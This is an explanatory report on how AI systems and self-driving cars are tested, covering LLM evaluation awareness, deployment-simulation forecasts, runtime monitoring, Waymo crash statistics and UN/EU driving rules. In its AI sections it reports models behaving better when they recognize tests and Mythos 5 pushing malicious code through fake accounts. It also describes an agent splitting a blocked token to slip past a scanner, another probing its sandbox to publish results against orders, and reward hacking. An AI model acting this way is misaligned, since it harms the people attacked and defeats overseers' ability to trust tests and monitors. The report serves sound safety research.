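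The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models before release, including for alignment, or whether they act as their developers intend. These tests indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI also names evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its sabotage tests, because models that recognize a test may change their behavior.

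Suspecting a test is weaker than identifying one correctly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's tendency to tell tests from real use and its ability to do so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching a model's written output for phrases such as "this is a test" would therefore miss most cases.

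Some tools translate a network's internal activity into text, which can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports signs of this unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. This contrast matters more than the rates themselves, because suspicion would not make the tests misleading if it were equally common in tests and in use.

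Models can start to reason about being tested even if developers don't train them to recognize tests. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model could recognize every test and still behave as it does in use. To find out whether recognition changes its behavior, researchers can run the same test while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognition.

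In an experiment quoted by Ivanov, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suppressed one internal representation of being in a test, and misaligned behavior increased moderately. Suppressing random representations had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not just a side effect of interfering with the network. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior.

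These experiments show that recognizing a test can make a model look safer than it is. They don't provide a general correction for test results, because the effect may differ between models and tasks, and recognition may not be fully suppressed.

Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was connected to what it did. A judge used evidence from the model's internal activity to score test transcripts from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. A critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines these results.

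This is much closer to a failure of premise 4 than suspicion alone is, but it doesn't show whether the affected choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change.

The strength of the evidence from alignment tests depends on how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and suspects a test in 960 of them. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 40 passes are evidence about its behavior in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7%. If suspicion has no effect, all 1,000 passes count and the bound is 0.3%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but the share of runs in which the model suspects a test isn't enough to determine it.

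### A real attack during a test

Treating a situation as a test can also make a model's behavior worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 deliberate access to the internet during a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

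In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

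When a model behaves badly in a test and its reasoning describes the victims as simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers still treat the behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. If a model can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated, it could make the same mistake in use.

Other tests have also had real consequences. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In those cases, the models had better reason to treat their targets as simulated.

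Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one from test awareness may not. Rerunning the exercise with that awareness suppressed in the newer models could help settle the question.

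### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make tests harder to recognize is to build them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of conversations with an existing model, removes the last response from each and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. Because the random sample follows the operational profile, the results give failure rates directly. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviors in real conversations and compares the rates.

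The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at how often each occurred in use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the new method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The simulated conversations triggered evaluation awareness about as often as real ones did, and far less often than traditional tests.

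However, the method wasn't clearly more accurate than assuming that rates of misbehavior would stay the same as in the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but developers don't know in advance which cases these will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its training rewards it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

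To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new responses to conversations from its own release. Any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that worked differently. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, because the conversations used for forecasting came from users of an older model. In this case, failures of premise 4 were a bigger problem than errors in the operational profile (premise 3).

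The environment is harder to reproduce for an agent. To replay last month's request to pay an invoice, developers must restore the orders, supplier records and account balance as they were then, and simulate the bank's response to whatever the new model does. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulated tools, including for agents used inside OpenAI. However, their main comparison examined only the next response in ChatGPT conversations, and it excluded business customers and OpenAI's coding agent.

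Random samples of real use also contain few rare cases. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could apply the team's forecasting method to samples of past use. This would help with scale but not with new kinds of request.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection, WildChat, and got weaker but still informative forecasts.

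### What limited use has revealed

Developers can let their own staff use a model under close monitoring before releasing it more widely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Limited internal use of this model revealed failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

In one case, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. The scanner never processed the whole token, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

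Longer runs can also expose failures that shorter tests miss. In a separate internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which was meant to block access to outside systems, and then published the results. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded a pass, just as a school-bus test would have if it had ended when the Waymo car first stopped.

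According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

OpenAI replies that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers must combine tests with a limited release that they can stop. It paused access to its long-running model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions. When it replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in several weeks after it restored access. The replays are evidence that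 the repairs work on known failures, but they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure because they came from the same incidents that had guided the repairs.

Anthropic permits evaluation awareness but encourages consistent behavior. According to the document that sets out Claude's intended character, as quoted by cheema, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic has also become less confident in its conclusions, and after the incidents in security tests it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low".

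Outsiders can check such an assessment only if they can examine the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need this access to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, and to repeat tests with that awareness suppressed. Without this access, they can see that a model passed but can't tell whether it would have passed if it hadn't recognized the test.

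## Evidence from operation and what regulators require

Records of real use avoid several problems with tests. Scenarios occur at their natural frequency, nobody has to list them in advance, and the results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But rare failures can take years to appear, and the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

### What road miles can show

The bound for passed tests also applies to miles driven. After n miles without a failure, a car's failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule and two stricter ones to US crash statistics.

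| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show that the car's rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers, if it is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

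The 275 million miles are enough only if no deaths occur. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes far more driving because it requires about 96 failures. A count of 96 has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √96 ≈ 19, or about 20%.

Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so 275 million miles would have taken it more than two and a half years. Its software would change many times in that period. Counting every mile toward the newest version assumes that no update made the car less safe. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the update that caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

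Evidence accumulates much faster for LLM agents than for driving models. A million requests in one day without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, if the requests were independent. But this only works if someone notices the failures, and a payment to the wrong supplier, unlike a car crash, may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Combining miles with earlier evidence

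Conservative Bayesian inference lets developers combine evidence from miles driven with what assessors already believe from tests and design reviews. Bishop, Povyakalo and other researchers developed the method for safety-critical software, and later work applied it to automated cars.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which is hard to justify in detail. In the conservative method, assessors make only one or two statements about the rate. The calculation then uses the distribution that fits those statements and gives the least favorable result.

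Suppose assessors believe with probability c that a car's death rate is at most ε, and they want to show that it is no higher than the human rate, p. The least favorable distribution puts probability c on exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death,

confidence = c × e^(−εn) / [c × e^(−εn) + (1 − c) × e^(−pn)]

The table shows how many miles without a death would raise this confidence to 95% if ε is a tenth of the human rate.

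| Initial confidence that the car is at least ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving required, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. Assessors would also have to justify the 90% probability, and they can't get it from a coverage figure, because covering 90% of a catalog doesn't make it 90% likely that a car is ten times safer than human drivers.

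After a death, the assessors must also state a lower limit for the death rate. Without one, the least favorable distribution would give the safe cases a death rate of exactly zero. The death rules out that rate, so confidence would fall to zero.

### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through the end of January 2025. The researchers matched the human crash data to the same places and road types. The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it.

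| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Crashes with any injury and crashes with an airbag deployed were also significantly less common overall. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often in those cities, and no coverage figure could have shown this. The interval for serious injuries is wide because serious crashes are rare.

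The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, human drivers would average 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would rule out only death rates above about five times the human rate.

The results also don't transfer automatically to a new city. At the national injury rate, Waymo would need 3.9 million miles there without an injury to show that its cars were no worse than average. The study ended before the school-bus update and before the freeway incidents that led to recalls, so it doesn't measure how safe the later software was. A crash rate also wouldn't include most of the school-bus violations, because the cars didn't hit anyone.

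### Limits on use and monitoring in cars

Developers can also restrict the system to conditions for which they have evidence. The British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA argues in its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that a system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry should not be permitted to operate in Milton Keynes. It considered approvals for driving anywhere impracticable in the foreseeable future because roads vary too much. Learned models perform worse in unfamiliar cities, which supports this caution, but the restriction means developers must run new tests in each place.

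Restrictions can also change during a trip. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) describes degraded modes, in which a car slows down, stops making certain maneuvers or avoids part of a route after a fault or in bad weather. If it can't continue safely, it needs a fallback such as stopping. The consultancy adds that developers must treat any foreseeable situation that demands an immediate response as inside the ODD. If a child runs into the road, for example, the car has no time to hand over control or leave the area.

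A monitor's benefit depends on how often it is right. In the earlier example of a catalog with a thousand classes, the upper bound on the failure rate was about 40 in 100,000 scenarios, and about 37 of those came from situations that belonged to no class. A monitor that recognized 90% of these situations and stopped the car safely each time would lower the bound to about 7 in 100,000.

But suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar scenarios. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 100 scenarios a day would make about 1,000 needless stops a day and 33 justified ones. Some of the needless stops would be dangerous, such as those in a freeway lane. Learned models are even harder to monitor, because the monitor can classify a scene as normal when it contains a detail that causes the model to make an error, such as a missing traffic cone.

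### Monitoring agents while they act

For an LLM agent, the equivalent of a speed limit is a restriction on its tools. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, each applied as soon as the information it needs is available.

Before the agent acts, the user layer checks whether the request is authorized and whether the plan matches the request and complies with policy. The operational layer checks whether current conditions lie within the ODD. It also sets a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and tools, and the number of steps the agent may take before a checkpoint. Outside the ODD, it restricts the plan or hands control to a person. The functional layer monitors each action as it happens and corrects or stops it.

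In the researchers' example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan to enter during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Checking the original plan could not have revealed that the resident would step out, so the researchers consider a single filter on the model's input and output insufficient.

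The proposal offers probabilities instead of absolute guarantees. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that each layer's guarantee holds. Then

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works in 99% of tasks, at least 97% of tasks are safe, even if the layers' failures are related. A more precise formula multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given that the first has, and then by the probability that the third works given that both have.

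Another formula in the paper is wrong. It takes the bound above and adds, for each pair of layers, the probability that both fail. The paper presents the result as a tighter lower bound. If all three layers fail on exactly the same 1% of tasks, the formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%, but the true figure is 99%. Subtracting the probability that all three fail at once corrects the formula.

Even the correct formulas need failure probabilities estimated from tests. A guarantee of no more than one unsafe task in 10,000 would allow each layer to fail about once in 30,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 90,000 independent trials of each layer without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that steps in an agent's run are not independent, so standard bounds don't apply directly. They also acknowledge that developers must estimate the probabilities again whenever they replace the model.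 Runtime monitoring reduces the harm from untested situations but doesn't remove the need for statistical evidence.

The guarantee also assumes that the layers have accurate information about the world. If a fraudster has already changed a supplier's bank details, the payment agent's checks may all approve a transfer to the fraudster. The design covers only one agent and does not check whether messages from other agents are trustworthy. It also does not guarantee that the agent will be useful, since a layer that blocked everything would satisfy the safety conditions.

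This position paper does not test the full design, but there is evidence for parts of it. It cites AgentSpec, a set of enforced rules that prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases. VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero without a large loss in completed tasks. Both systems enforce rules about what the agent should do, but neither checks whether the agent is operating within its ODD.

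### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have had to decide how much of this evidence to require before a car goes on sale. On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under different treaties.

Neither No. 185 nor the GTR applies everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) circulated No. 185 as a draft on July 30. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, it will be adopted and could enter into force at the end of January 2027. The GTR requires further action by each country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), signatories are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national rules, and any that decide they can't must explain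 why.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system. They must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor and report the system's performance after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* summarizes the central requirement as driving at least as well as a competent human.

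The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary of the drafts, explains that a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation and that a designated assessor may review it under the GTR. The regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. This standard makes premise 1 easier to meet, because the catalog doesn't have to contain everything that could happen. However, after an unusual crash, the manufacturer and the regulator may disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable.

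These draft rules depend less on fixed tests than traditional vehicle regulations do. The co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a European Commission proposal from April on how to interpret the coverage paragraph. Assessors could consider the operating environment, the behaviors the car must be capable of, the types of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules, as well as how these four depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of them can robustly document coverage on its own. For example, a manufacturer could test every type of scenario in dry weather and lane keeping in rain, but never test a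 cut-in on a wet road.

These four items specify what assessors should examine but not how much coverage is enough. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, interprets the regulation as requiring each manufacturer to document its own metrics and targets. Under that interpretation, an assessor must also judge the bins used to calculate the coverage percentage.

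The human benchmark is similarly flexible. A guidance proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept, asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore use different benchmarks to justify the same level of safety.

### Reports from service and the gap for learned models

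Crashes are too infrequent to give an early warning, so safety reports may also use indicators of near misses. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded everyday driving. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identifies the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision does so about 83% of the time. These indicators could reveal a deterioration before anyone is hurt, but they are little help in detecting failures that don't involve short distances, such as driving past a stopped school bus with plenty of room.

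The rules do not yet have provisions specific to end-to-end driving. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the problems these systems raise, discuss whether they need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. It said that a model's decisions are hard to understand, its behavior is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. The same problems make it hard to infer from tested cases how a system will behave in untested ones. For now, an assessor would have to apply the general safety case rules to a system whose developers may not be able to explain why it passed a test.

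The group has also started to consider remote assistance. A British paper from October suggests requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. The problem in Austin was different, because Waymo's assistant did respond, but with a wrong answer that the car followed.

Meanwhile, the United States is writing voluntary guidance. NHTSA plans chapters on safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance, and comments are due to close in July 2027. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that several concepts in the draft GTR were too vague and that its provisions could expose confidential business information. Clearer requirements would help manufacturers plan, but they could easily meet a fixed coverage percentage by choosing convenient categories, so some vagueness may be necessary to avoid a bad metric.

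### How the EU regulation compares

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, uses many of the same tools as No. 185: a description of the ODD, scenarios, the manufacturer's own documentation and reports from service. It already provided for criteria to judge whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, so Foretellix's claim that No. 185 is the first regulation to require evidence of coverage is only partly right.

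The EU regulation sorts scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are ordinary, foreseeable interactions. Critical scenarios include edge cases and conditions such as heavy rain or low sun that lead to emergency operation. Failure scenarios begin with a broken component. When adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only vehicles operating in a predefined area or on a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking in predefined facilities. These limits make a scenario catalog easier to complete because the manufacturer knows the roads in advance. The Commission has since amended the regulation.

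Under the EU standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD. The UN benchmark is instead a competent and careful driver. Crash statistics for manually driven vehicles include tired, drunk and distracted drivers, so a comparison such as Waymo's is more direct evidence of meeting the EU standard than the UN one.

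Under the regulation, the approved software also has an identification number, which helps an authority check whether the system on the road is the one it approved (premise 5). The authority can use the number to detect that the software has changed, but not to determine which old test results still apply.

### Testing on the public

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainties within the approval process. The regulation limits where vehicles drive, requires tests of the whole system's behavior instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relies on road tests and surveillance after release. Eriksson concludes that this approach removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

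It is largely accurate to call early deployment an experiment on the public. If it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, no approval process can provide that evidence before many cars are in use. Pedestrians and other drivers take part without being asked. A ban would avoid the experiment but would also keep a system that might prevent deaths off the road. The practical choice is how many people to expose at each stage and who sees the results.

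Staged release can limit the public's exposure to failures. After a fleet completes N scenarios without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/N. If the next stage includes as many scenarios as all the earlier ones combined, the fleet could average three failures during that stage, whatever N is. If each stage adds only a tenth as many scenarios as the fleet has already completed, the average is at most 0.3. But the launch is slower, because increasing the total a hundredfold then takes 49 stages instead of seven.

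This arithmetic works only if someone notices failures and can stop the fleet before the next stage, and if conditions stay the same from one stage to the next. The count starts over when the fleet moves from city streets to freeways or receives a major software update. A developer that expands into new conditions and keeps the old count is taking a larger risk than it has calculated.

### Europe's decision on Tesla

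Staged release also depends on trust in whoever judges the evidence. Europe's dispute over Tesla's supervised driving system shows how little outsiders may know about that evidence, since the public can't inspect it. Tesla has renamed the system from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving. It is a learned system, but it requires an attentive driver, so No. 185 and the EU regulation on driverless vehicles do not apply to it.

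The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 and has since promoted its adoption across the EU. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW won't explain how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system was safe. RDW told Reuters that these details would reveal Tesla's trade secrets. Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential.

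Reuters had also found that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated US safety figures. RDW replied that it hadn't relied on them and had done its own extensive tests on closed tracks and public roads, but it didn't specify how it measured safety. Later emails showed that Tesla had pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*.

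Outsiders can't check any of the argument's premises without the test conditions, the number of runs and the failures. They can't tell which scenarios RDW included, whether the results apply to the current software, or how much of the measured safety came from the human driver. None of this proves that the system is unsafe or that RDW tested it badly, and a company can dispute a bill even for a thorough review.

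Political support has grown anyway. Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval across the EU in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of 27 member states, three short of the number Tesla needs (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The European Commission still requires safety-related changes before it can approve the software for the whole EU (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Member states may vote on December 15, according to *EU approval of Tesla Assisted Driving (formerly Tesla FSD)* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organization.

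ETSC wants an EU agency to collect data on assisted and automated driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. It argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that transparency should be the default. Some details, such as source code and model weights, do need protection, but RDW could still publish the types of scenario it tested, the number of runs, the software version, and how often the driver had to intervene.
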